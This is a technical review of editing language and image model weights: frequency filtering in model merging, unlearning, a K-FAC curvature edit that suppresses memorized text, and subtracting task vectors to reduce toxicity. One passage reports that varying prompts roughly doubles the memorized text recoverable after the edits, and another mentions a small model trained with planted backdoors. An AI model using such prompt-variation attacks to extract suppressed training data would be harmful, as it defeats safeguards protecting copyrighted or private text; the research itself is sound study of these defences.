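Zheng and Wang took the Fourier transform of the task vectors and found that their strengths differed most at low frequencies. The more the strengths differed, the worse the merged model performed. They therefore delete the low frequencies of each task vector before merging:

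$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,H(v_i)$$

Here θ_pre is the original model's weights, v_i is the task vector for task i, H is the filter that removes low frequencies, and λ_i sets how much task i contributes.

In a merge of eight copies of an image model, the filter raised average accuracy from 70.1 to 77.0 percent, and a better choice of λ_i raised it to 78.1 percent. The eight separate models averaged 90.5 percent. Keeping the low frequencies instead of the high ones did much worse. The method also worked on three copies of Llama 2 13B, one fine-tuned for following instructions, one for mathematics and one for programming. The merged model averaged 61.5 on tests of the three skills, compared with 57.9 for the best earlier method that needed no extra training or data.

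Zheng and Wang also filtered one task vector at a time. Filtering made the model slightly worse on its own task but improved its performance on other tasks by a larger amount. They conclude that the low frequencies of a task vector carry information specific to its task. The results above come from filtering alone. The full version of FREE-Merging also stores the roughly 1 percent of weights that changed most in each task vector, rescales them and adds them back when an input belongs to that task, which recovers some of the lost information.

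### Whether the two results conflict

FRONT treats the low frequencies of a model's whole weights as general, while FREE-Merging treats the low frequencies of changes to the weights as task-specific. FREE-Merging's filter removes the low frequencies from every task vector, so the merged model's low frequencies are exactly those of the original model until the full version of the method adds some weights back. To that extent, both methods preserve low frequencies from pretraining.

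The finding that low frequencies stay stable during fine-tuning is also compatible with FREE-Merging. Shen and colleagues measure stability by cosine similarity, which depends on the size of a change relative to the original weights. Suppose the low-frequency part of the weights has length 10, the high-frequency part has length 1, and fine-tuning moves each by 1 at right angles to its original direction. The cosine similarity is 0.995 for the low-frequency part and 0.71 for the high-frequency part, although both moved equally far. So low frequencies can look stable in the whole model and still contain much of what fine-tuning added.

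The explanations are harder to reconcile. Shen and colleagues present a theorem that fine-tuning at first changes the weights almost entirely in the high frequencies. If this continued throughout fine-tuning, a task vector would have little in its low frequencies and removing them should hardly matter, but it mattered a lot in Zheng and Wang's experiments.

### Smooth functions and smooth weights

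The theorem divides a new task into a smooth part that many tasks share and a sharp part specific to that task. It assumes that the pretrained model already handles the smooth part, so fine-tuning only has to fit the sharp part. It also assumes that smooth functions need only low-frequency weights, while sharp functions need high-frequency ones. It follows almost directly from these assumptions that adjusting low-frequency weights can't do much to fit the sharp part.

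Shen and colleagues use spectral bias to link functions to weights, but spectral bias concerns how the output varies with the input, not how weights vary along a matrix. A neuron that adds up four inputs with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 computes a linear function, exactly as smooth as with the weights 1, 1, −1, −1. Yet only the first set of weights has most of its energy at the highest frequency.

The same thing happens inside a network, where renumbering the hidden neurons reorders the weights without changing the function. The table gives the energy at each frequency for three orderings of the same four weights.

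| Order of the weights | Flat | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0% | 85.4% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0% | 14.6% | 0% | 85.4% |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Reordering can therefore move most of the energy from one end of the frequency spectrum to the other. It also means that the same cut to the same network can produce different models. If the neurons are A, B, C and D, with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, keeping only the two slowest waves changes B's weight from 1 to 0.50. If the neurons are listed in the order A, C, B, D before the same cut, B's weight becomes −0.21.

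Compression research suggests that this is a practical problem in real networks. Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2020), in *Tensor Reordering for CNN Compression*, examined a layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found that its energy was not concentrated at low frequencies. Deleting high frequencies throughout the network destroyed its accuracy even when the compression was mild. They then rearranged the weights so that similar ones were next to each other, which made the low frequencies important, before deleting high frequencies and restoring the original arrangement. The network lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy when compressed this way to 60 percent of its size.

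Others have reached similar conclusions. In *NeRN*, Ashkenazi, Rimon and colleagues (2022) trained one network to predict the weights of another, and they write that there is "clearly no reason" for neighboring filters to have similar values. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) consider weight matrices typically unstructured, so they sort the rows and columns by size before applying the DCT. Even after sorting, fine-tuning within the strongest frequencies generally worked less well than within the largest singular directions.

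Shen and colleagues got the opposite result when they used a 12-layer DeiT-Ti to initialize a 6-layer one. The DCT version reached 63.3 percent and the SVD version 53.0 percent. The change of size probably explains the difference. A DCT spectrum is easy to shorten or extend, but singular directions from one matrix don't fit a matrix with different dimensions. This makes the DCT convenient for resizing, but it doesn't make its frequencies a better guide to the knowledge in a model's weights.

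### Where the order may be real

Shen and colleagues report that energy is distributed differently across frequencies in pretrained classifiers than in randomly initialized ones. They use this to support their view that training makes neurons correlated and so concentrates the energy.

But correlated neurons needn't be neighbors. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, the weights start as independent random numbers, and standard training methods treat all neurons alike, so every ordering of the trained neurons is equally likely. Averaged over the three orderings in the table, the slow, middle and fast waves each have a third of the energy. In longer lists too, only the flat wave can differ from the others on average, because it records the mean of the weights, which doesn't depend on their order. Some of what FRONT keeps and Zheng and Wang's filter deletes may be these means.

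The case for a frequency transform is stronger along other directions in the block of weights. Layers run in a fixed order, so shuffling them would change the network. The weights in a small image filter correspond to neighboring pixels, and attention channels are grouped by head. The layers of a transformer also read from and write to a shared set of channels, so channel 7 means the same thing in every layer. A transform across layers could therefore pick out what the layers have in common, at least for weights attached to those channels.

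FRONT's results partly fit this. Halving only the number of layers gave the 63.3 percent mentioned above, halving only the width gave 56.9 percent, and random weights gave 40.6 percent. Shen and colleagues attribute the lower figure for halved width to disruption of the weights' dimensional structure. They also say that FRONT usually works poorly between a transformer and a purely convolutional network, whose weights don't share the same directions.

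Fine-tuned copies of one model inherit its neuron order, so Zheng and Wang's filter at least acts on each copy in the same way. One could test whether frequency itself matters by shuffling the neurons, applying the filter, and then restoring their original order. If the merged model were just as good, the benefit must come from something other than neuron order, such as shrinking the changes or removing their means.

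Training can also make the order meaningful. A refined version of FRONT penalizes high frequencies while the source model trains. With the best penalty, keeping the lowest third of frequencies in each direction gave 67.1 percent accuracy, compared with 67.9 percent from keeping them all. Ashkenazi and colleagues likewise trained image classifiers to have smooth weights, which slightly reduced their accuracy.

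A language model can apparently learn general patterns with its weights restricted to either end of the frequency spectrum. In *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space*, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained small language models whose weights could use only some DCT frequencies. With a tenth of the usual number of parameters, a model restricted to what they call high frequencies needed 1.44 bits to encode each character of text, and one restricted to low frequencies needed 1.50 (lower is better). An ordinary network of the same size needed 1.47. They may have the labels reversed, because they place the "high" frequencies where the standard DCT has the lowest. Either way, the gap was small, and they call the choice between the two ends arbitrary for text.

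### Removing knowledge by frequency

These experiments measure how well a model learns from a given initialization, combines several tasks, or performs after compression. None tests whether a model has lost a particular piece of knowledge. No published study appears to have removed a chosen fact or subject from a model by deleting frequencies from its weights.

The nearest case is a medical imaging method from *Enable the Right to be Forgotten with Federated Client Unlearning* (Deng, Luo and Chen, 2024), designed for hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging their images. When one hospital leaves, the method makes the model forget that hospital's data through further training, which pushes the model's internal features away from their current state and toward those of a model that was never trained on that hospital's images. Every ten steps, the method restores the low frequencies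 of the original weights, on the theory that they hold what all the hospitals' data have in common. The remaining hospitals then train the model a little more.

Deng and colleagues also ran the method without the frequency step. They judged forgetting by the model's error rate on the departed hospital's images, which should match the error rate of a model retrained without those images.

| | Brain hemorrhage | Skin lesions |
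|---|---|---|
| Error on forgotten images, original model | 6.6% | 30.0% |
| Same, retrained model (the target) | 12.3% | 35.4% |
| Same, with frequency step | 11.4% | 34.5% |
| Same, without frequency step | 11.8% | 33.7% |
| Test accuracy, with / without frequency step | 86.4% / 85.4% | 81.7% / 80.9% |
| Running time, with / without frequency step | 177 s / 1,831 s | 156 s / 1,579 s |

The frequency step made the method about ten times as fast and slightly more accurate, but forgetting was slightly worse in one test and slightly better in the other. The step mainly protects what the model should keep. The task is also much easier than removing virology from a language model, because the departed hospital's images show the same conditions as the other hospitals' images, and the model should still be able to diagnose them. *Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)* (2026)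 uses the same frequency step with a different forgetting method.

Other unlearning papers use "frequency" and "spectral" for different operations. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) filters the frequencies of images, not the weights, while training an image generator to forget. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that changing the form of each weight update improves results on WMDP and other tests. "Spectral" here refers to the singular values of the update, and the forget set still determines what the model loses.

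## Editing language models by loss curvature

Computing the singular values or frequencies of a weight matrix doesn't require running the model. The edit by Merullo and colleagues also takes account of the text a model processes, keeping the parts of a matrix that matter to predictions across a broad sample of text and deleting the rest. The edited model loses most of its ability to recite memorized text, along with about a quarter of its accuracy on one test of factual knowledge and a third on school mathematics problems.

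### From activations and gradients to a ranking

The method edits the matrices in a transformer's feed-forward layers one at a time. For each token, each matrix W takes a list of activations, a, and produces a list of outputs. Backpropagation then gives a list of gradients, g, which measure how much the loss would change if each output changed. The gradient for a single weight is the activation at its input times the gradient at its output, so the gradients for the whole matrix are gaᵀ.

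Merullo's team ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and averaged two matrices:

$$A=\mathbb{E}\left[aa^{\top}\right],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\left[gg^{\top}\right]$$

A records which activations tend to be large together, and G does the same for the gradients. K-FAC then estimates the Fisher information of W as

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A$$

where ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains that products of this form arise naturally in the curvature of neural networks. They also save a great deal of memory. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion.

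Each eigenvector of A is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue μ measures how strongly that pattern occurs in the sample. Each eigenvector of G is an output pattern, and its eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the loss is to it. With the eigenvectors as the columns of U_A and U_G, the matrix W becomes a table of coefficients:

$$C=U_G^{\top}\,W\,U_A$$

The coefficient C_ij is the strength with which W turns input pattern j into output pattern i. Its curvature is the product λ_i μ_j, which Merullo and colleagues call its curvature mass. They rank the coefficients by this product and keep them from the top down until the kept ones hold a chosen share of the total. They set the others to zero and convert the table back into an ordinary weight matrix:

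$$W_{\text{edited}}=U_G\,(C\odot M)\,U_A^{\top}$$

M has a 1 for every coefficient kept and a 0 for every coefficient deleted, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.

For example, suppose a 2-by-2 matrix has λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1). The four masses are:

| | Input pattern 1 (μ = 3) | Input pattern 2 (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output pattern 1 (λ = 4) | 12 | 4 |
| Output pattern 2 (λ = 1) | 3 | 1 |

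The total is 20. A 60 percent threshold keeps only the top-left coefficient, since 12 is exactly 60 percent of 20. A 75 percent threshold requires at least 15, so it keeps two coefficients, which sum to 12 + 4 = 16. The threshold is a share of curvature, so it is a poor guide to how much of the matrix survives. Here, keeping 60 percent of the curvature means deleting three of the four coefficients.

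The ranking does not depend on the sizes of the coefficients. Suppose the top-left coefficient is 0.1 and the bottom-left one is 3. Deleting a coefficient raises the average loss by roughly half its mass times the square of its value, so deleting the 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.06 and deleting the 3 would raise it by about 13.5. The 60 percent threshold keeps the 0.1 and deletes the 3. That would be a bad way to compress a model, but it may suit removing memorized text. A large coefficient with little curvature is a strong response to something that seldom comes up, and a memorized passage might well look like that.

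### Where K-FAC is inexact

*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two simplifications in K-FAC. The method treats each weight matrix separately, ignoring interactions between layers, and assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent, which in practice they aren't.

The independence assumption could matter a lot for memorization. Suppose one token in 100 triggers a certain input pattern and a certain output gradient, each with a squared strength of 100, while the other 99 trigger neither. The true average curvature for that pair is 100 × 100 / 100 = 100. K-FAC averages the two squared strengths separately, gets 1 for each, and multiplies them to get 1. For patterns that every token triggers equally, the estimate matches the true value.

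So K-FAC counts rarity twice, and it can rank a direction that few tokens use far lower than the exact Fisher information would. This error might even help suppress memorized text. The separation doesn't depend entirely on the error, since Bernstein and colleagues found a separation in small networks with the exact Fisher information, though only in some layers and with some samples. EK-FAC, a corrected version of K-FAC, drops the independence assumption, and it would be useful to know whether the edit works as well with EK-FAC.

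### Memorized and ordinary text at the two ends

Before deleting anything, Merullo's team checked whether the two ends of the ranking respond differently to memorized text. They used OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model with public training data, and measured how strongly its internal activations lined up with different parts of the ranking. At layer 22, the bottom half of the directions responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text. In the bands between them, the relative response to memorized text decreased from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

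Singular values separated the two kinds of text less consistently. They did so in a few places, but in the last layer the *largest* singular directions responded 26 percent more to memorized text. This is another reason not to assume that the ends of different spectra are equivalent.

A difference of about a quarter is only a tendency. Both kinds of text evidently use both ends of the curvature ranking, so researchers have to measure how much a deletion disrupts each kind.

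### How much recitation stops

The team searched the training data for passages that the model had memorized. A passage qualified if, after 64 tokens of it, the model's top prediction was correct for each of the next 48. They collected 1,000 of these passages and used half to tune their methods and half to test them. They also tested the methods on 512 historical quotations, which they had not used for tuning. The model had to supply the last eight tokens of each quotation.

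The best curvature edit changed two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, with a threshold of 60 percent. Merullo and colleagues compared it with plain SVD truncation and with Balanced Subnet (BSN), the method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*.

BSN needs examples of the text to remove. It gives each weight an on-off switch, trains the switches without changing the weights' values, and then deletes the selected weights. One part of the training objective favors selecting weights that the memorized passages depend on, and another penalizes selecting weights that ordinary text depends on. In a small model trained on number sequences with planted backdoors, a version without the penalty removed 99 percent of the memorized sequences but cut accuracy on ordinary ones from 97.0 to 61.6 percent. With the penalty, BSN removed all of the memorized sequences and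 kept accuracy at 96.8 percent. In the much larger Pythia-6.9B, it lowered recitation of memorized passages from 89.3 to 6.5 percent, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

The table gives results for OLMo-2 7B and a smaller version with about 1 billion parameters. "Training text" and "Quotations" give the percentage of each that the model still completed exactly.

| Edit | 7B: Training text | 7B: Quotations | 7B: Perplexity | 1B: Training text | 1B: Quotations | 1B: Perplexity |
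|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |
| BSN | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |

The methods differ most on the quotations. BSN suppressed training passages outside its forget set, presumably because they resembled the ones in it, but it failed to suppress most of the quotations. The curvature edit, which ranks its directions without a forget set, suppressed most of the passages and most of the quotations.

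Plain SVD comes surprisingly close to the curvature edit on the larger model. It did slightly better on the training text, with slightly lower perplexity, and fell behind by only about seven of the 512 quotations. The curvature edit leads more clearly on near-verbatim copying, which counts any completion at least 75 percent similar to the original. 23.8 percent of the quotations remained after the curvature edit, compared with 30.4 percent after SVD. The curvature edit also has a clear lead on the smaller model's quotations.

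Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD may work because a matrix's main singular directions happen to line up with the main patterns in its inputs, though they didn't test this. The 7B results alone are weak evidence that curvature is the right spectrum, because a well-chosen cut based on either SVD or curvature can stop most recitation.

Exact recitation is also easy to break. If an edited model had an independent 93 percent chance of getting each token right, it would complete only 3 percent of 48-token passages but 56 percent of eight-token quotations. The fall to 16.1 percent on quotations implies a chance of about 80 percent per token, so it is stronger evidence of disruption than the lower figure for the training text. A random edit that raised perplexity by the same amount would be a useful control, but the published comparison covers only the three methods in the table.

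The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 is equivalent to giving each correct token about a sixth less probability. According to the paper's abstract, the curvature edit gives lower perplexity than BSN, but this is true only for the larger model. The curvature edit also changed ordinary predictions more than BSN did. BSN got 0.97 and the curvature edit 0.91 on a score that is 1 when the model's ten most likely next tokens keep their original order.

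### What the edited model writes

Sample outputs show differences that the scores don't measure. After many memorized prompts, the BSN model wrote "measure measure measure" and little else. It sometimes did the same after ordinary prompts, such as "The opposite of up is", which it first completed with "down". The curvature-edited model usually wrote fluent text on a related subject.

The edited model's fluent output can still contain memorized text. Given the first words of the first Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," the curvature-edited 7B model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". The inserted "London" means the passage no longer counts as an exact recitation, but the model has clearly retained the book's opening. It also still recited the preamble to the United States Constitution without a mistake.

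The published samples of the test passages include website boilerplate, lists of HTML tags, Bible verses and a run of numbers that rise by ten. A model can continue the numbers by following the pattern, so not every test passage is memorized in the strict sense.

Huang and colleagues had recovered supposedly removed passages by altering the prompts, and Merullo's team ran a similar test. Altering the prompts raised the average length of exactly recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit, from 6.3 to 12.8 after SVD and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BSN. In Huang's experiments, the length had risen from 19 to 35 tokens after one older method and from 23 to 36 after another. An attacker can therefore recover less text after any of the three newer edits, but can still double the amount by varying the prompt.

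### The same edit on an image classifier

Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on ImageNet with random wrong labels on 10 percent of the training images. They edited the first and last of its 12 feed-forward layers, keeping 75 percent of the curvature.

| | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to those images | Accuracy on new images |
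|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Plain SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The two edits removed the wrong labels equally well, but the curvature edit did more to restore the right ones and improved accuracy on new images by 4.7 points. This result is better evidence for curvature than the results from the 7B language model. A classifier trained without wrong labels scored 77.2 percent on new images, so the curvature edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

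The language model got no such overall benefit, probably because memorized text, unlike a wrong label, seldom contradicts the general patterns in the data.

Merullo's team varied weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights toward zero, and found that stronger decay generally sharpened the contrast between the two ends. The contrast increased most at a weight decay of around 0.3, the standard setting for this type of classifier.

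### Which abilities the edit damages

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited 7B model on a wide range of tests and expressed each score as a percentage of the original model's. The scores were 95 to 106 percent for logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent for open-book questions, which come with a text that contains the answer. They were 74 to 86 percent for closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory, 66 to 74 percent for mathematics, and 3 to 16 percent for recitation.

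The table gives some of the scores behind these ranges, in percent.

| Test | Before | Curvature edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (true-or-false logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts, from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
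| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |

The two versions of TriviaQA make the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in where the answer comes from. The model kept 95 percent of its score when the answer was in the text it was given, and 83 percent when the answer had to come from its weights. This fits the idea of a "cognitive core" that can use knowledge stored outside it.

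The evidence that logic improves is weaker, and it is safer to say that performance stays about the same. The figure of 106 percent comes from the Boolean expressions test, where the gain of 4.8 points is only 12 more correct answers out of 250. The model also improved at working out the order of three objects, from 56.4 to 60.8 percent, but got slightly worse with seven objects, from 32.8 to 30.4 percent.

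The range for mathematics excludes the worst result, multi-step arithmetic, on which the edited model kept only 40 percent of its original score. This task is part of BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks on which the model lost 2.4 points on average. Multi-step arithmetic and object counting accounted for more than 60 percent of that loss. The average loss on the other 25 tasks was 1.0 point.

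Of the facts tested, the edit most impaired recall of rare ones, such as the names of companies' chief executives. Merullo and colleagues ranked the 26 kinds of relation they tested by a measure related to how often each pair of names appears together. They took this measure from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ranking is approximate, but the gap between its two ends is large.

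BSN cut recitation of the training passages to 6.0 percent and still kept 98 percent of the model's score on closed-book TriviaQA, so a model can lose most of its recitation of training text without losing many facts. However, BSN also reduced accuracy at sorting words from 13.6 to 0.4 percent, and accuracy at judging whether statements about sport are plausible from 84.0 to 66.4 percent. The curvature edit removes both recitation and factual recall because both depend on directions at the low end of its ranking, but other ways of choosing weights can separate them to some extent.

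### Why arithmetic suffers

The drop in mathematics performance seems to come largely from calculation errors. In a GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had and found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the edited model's mathematics score fell by a third while its computer science score stayed the same.

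Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized the answers to arithmetic problems, much as people memorize multiplication tables. Or it may calculate them using narrow, precise directions that little else uses. They cite research supporting each explanation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) describes models solving arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified method, which resembles the dials in Rangamani's network.

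The activations are consistent with both explanations. Arithmetic prompts, like memorized passages, activate the bottom-ranked directions more than ordinary text does, which correctly predicts that the edit will hurt arithmetic. But a direction's rank depends on how much the sample uses it, so even a general method of addition would rank low if few of the 20 million tokens involve adding numbers.

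BSN deletes weights that memorized passages depend on, yet the multi-step arithmetic score fell only from 29.2 to 27.2 percent, and 90 percent of the GSM8K score remained. If arithmetic relied on the same weights as recitation, BSN should have done more harm. This tentatively favors the second explanation, in which arithmetic and recitation share a region of the spectrum but not many of the same weights. The sheep problem also fits, since an answer with one wrong digit looks more like a calculation that lost precision than a forgotten fact, but it is only one example.

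A more direct test would use sums too long for the model to have memorized. There are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, compared with only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. If the edit reduced accuracy on the longer sums by the same proportion, the memorized-answer explanation would be hard to defend. Another test would add arithmetic to the sample and recompute the curvature. The directions used for arithmetic should then rank higher and remain after the edit, whatever they encode.

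Goodfire suggests making the edit and then training the model on the few lost abilities worth having. That might work well for arithmetic, but it wouldn't help decide which of the thousands of lost facts to restore.

### Removal in bulk

The edit removes what the sample seldom uses, and it has no setting for subject. Its effect on different fields can be seen in the MMLU-Pro scores:

| Subject | Before | Curvature edit | BSN |
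|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 42.7% | 43.7% | 43.2% |
| Computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| Biology | 47.8% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
| Health | 34.5% | 30.1% | 34.0% |
| Chemistry | 16.3% | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

An edit that stopped 97 percent of the model's recitation of training text left it with 95 percent of its biology score and all of its computer science score. The chemistry score fell more, perhaps because many chemistry questions require calculation. A developer who wants to remove hazardous biology and keep everything else would want nearly the opposite result.

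The edit could affect more obscure knowledge differently from what these exam questions test. If it affects the names of rare pathogen strains as it does the names of chief executives, it would remove many of them but keep well-documented virology. A user could often supply the missing names, since the edited model uses information in the prompt nearly as well as the original.

Targeting a subject requires information about it. A developer can provide that information by changing the sample that defines the ranking, or by using a forget set to choose the edit and curvature only to limit side effects. *CurvDelta* (2026) takes the second approach by confining an unlearning update to flat directions, and *CrispEdit* (2026) takes the same approach to correcting facts.

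### Limits and attempts at replication

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely. They expect that memorized text would tend to resurface after further training or other changes to the weights. They also warn that K-FAC may be numerically unreliable for the smallest eigenvalues, though they believe this doesn't affect the edit.

Ranking the directions requires only unlabeled text, but a developer still needs examples of what the edit should suppress to decide which layers to edit and how aggressively. The edit doesn't train on these examples. The team tried combinations of up to three layers with thresholds from 60 to 90 percent, and chose among them by measuring recitation of known memorized passages. The threshold they chose was the most aggressive one they tried. Goodfire hopes that statistics of the data might eventually replace this search.

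The experiments of Bernstein and colleagues come closest to an independent check, but they used small networks. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project by the Hugging Face user omrifahn, provides code and instructions for repeating the experiment on a language model, OLMo-2 1B. Its description lists the original paper's figures as expected results but reports no new measurements, so it doesn't yet confirm or contradict them.

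The paper doesn't specify which layers to edit in the smaller model, so omrifahn has to guess and proposes layers 11 to 13 of 16, at about the same relative depth as in the larger one. The instructions also tell users to download OLMo-1B-0724, which appears to belong to an earlier generation than OLMo-2. A different result could therefore come from the wrong layers or the wrong model as easily as from a flaw in the original finding.

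*K-FAC Memorization Suppression* does add one idea worth testing, a ranking that takes the size of each coefficient into account:

$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,|C_{ij}|^2$$

Apart from a factor of one half, this is the estimated increase in loss from deleting the coefficient. In the 2-by-2 example, ranking coefficients this way would keep the 3 and delete the 0.1. This ranking should harm ordinary predictions less for the same number of deletions. But if memorized passages depend on large coefficients in flat directions, it would also preserve some of the text that the edit is supposed to suppress.

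## Adding and subtracting task vectors

A curvature ranking shows which directions a broad sample of text uses least, but not which of them concern a chosen subject. Task arithmetic identifies the subject by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the material to be forgotten and recording how the weights change. The developer then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. This method has made language models less toxic and image models worse at chosen tasks. Later methods, some based on SVD or curvature, are designed to subtract only the part of the change that is specific to the target.

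### Moving the weights the other way

If θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ_ft the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector τ and the edited model are

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-\alpha\tau$$

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has just two weights, 2.0 and 1.0, and fine-tuning on insulting comments changes them to 2.3 and 0.6. The task vector is (0.3, −0.4). With α = 1, subtracting it gives weights of 1.7 and 1.4, and with α = 0.5 it gives 1.85 and 1.2. No training has ever visited this new point. The hope is that if a step one way makes the model more insulting, a step the other way makes it less so.

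In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tested this on CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, and on the language model GPT-2. They tried to make CLIP forget one of eight tasks at a time, such as reading digits or naming car models, and used ImageNet as the control. For GPT-2, they fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, and used a classifier to count the toxic texts among 1,000 that the edited model generated.

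| Edit | CLIP: target tasks | CLIP: ImageNet | GPT-2 Large: toxic texts | GPT-2 Large: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Gradient ascent means fine-tuning the model to do worse on the target, which here severely damaged its performance on everything else. In CLIP, a random vector reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did but barely affected the target tasks, so the effect on those tasks depends on the direction of the change.

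The control scores are good partly because of how the team chose α. For CLIP, they took the largest value that kept at least 95 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy, and for GPT-2 the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The experiments therefore show how much a model forgets when the decline in its control performance is limited to a fixed amount. Smaller models forgot less. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium, but only from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small.

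On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the subtraction lowered CLIP's accuracy from 76.4 to 2.7 percent. A model that always gave the same digit would score about 10 percent. To score so far below that, the edited model must still distinguish many of the digits, so the subtraction seems to have changed its answers more than it removed the information needed to recognize them.

The team mostly removed behaviors and tasks. The identities of about a thousand celebrities in photographs were the closest thing to a body of facts, and subtraction worked less well on them than on tasks such as reading text in images.

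### Why other abilities might survive

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), and they speculate that this is why the vectors can be combined with little interference. The largest overlaps were between related tasks, such as reading digits and recognizing traffic signs. However, random vectors with very many entries are also usually close to orthogonal. With 100 million entries, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of what task vectors do.

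Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, derive a limit on the damage. If a developer subtracts the vector for task i, the loss on another task j rises by at most

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_0-\alpha\tau_i)-\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_0)\;\le\;L_j\,C\left(\tfrac{3}{2}+\varepsilon\right)$$

Here C is an upper limit on the squared length of every task vector, L_j is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss on task j, and ε is the largest overlap between any two task vectors, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are fully aligned. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning on each task continued until the gradient was zero, that the curvature limit holds throughout the region the edit reaches, and that α is between 0 and 1.

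Even when the task vectors don't overlap, the theorem's limit on harm falls only from 2.5 to 1.5 times L_jC. That is still three times the most that fine-tuning on task j could have lowered its loss under the same assumptions, which is 0.5 times L_jC. The limit depends mainly on the vectors being short and the curvature being low, and much less on the angles between the vectors. Zeng and colleagues note that orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee good results when combining vectors.

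This is because a task vector reflects what the model still had to learn and leaves out what it could already do. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the sum of each weight times its input. The control task has two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the model is already right on (1, −1), so fine-tuning moves the weights only along (1, 1). A forget vector along (1, −1) is at right angles to that change, but subtracting it makes the model's output on (1, −1) wrong.

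A single control test may miss such damage. Zeng and colleagues also compressed the eight CLIP vectors into four principal components plus their average, then rebuilt each vector from those. These can't exactly reproduce all eight nearly orthogonal vectors, so each rebuilt vector must have been partly a blend of the others. Subtracting the rebuilt vectors still gave 17.8 percent accuracy on the target tasks and 72.4 percent on ImageNet, about the same as subtracting the originals. Neither number measures any extra harm to the other seven tasks.

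### What else the vector carries

Fine-tuning a model on virology papers would teach it virology, but would also push it toward academic English, the layout of a journal article, and vocabulary that virology shares with the rest of biology. The task vector contains all of this, so subtracting it removes some of each.

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, try to filter out the general part using SVD. They begin by fine-tuning the model on harmless text of the same kind, such as non-toxic comments from the same website, which gives an auxiliary vector τ_aux. They compute the SVD of each adapted weight matrix, with output patterns U and input patterns V. They then fine-tune the original model on the toxic comments and express the resulting change ΔW in those patterns:

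$$S=U^{\top}\,\Delta W\,V$$

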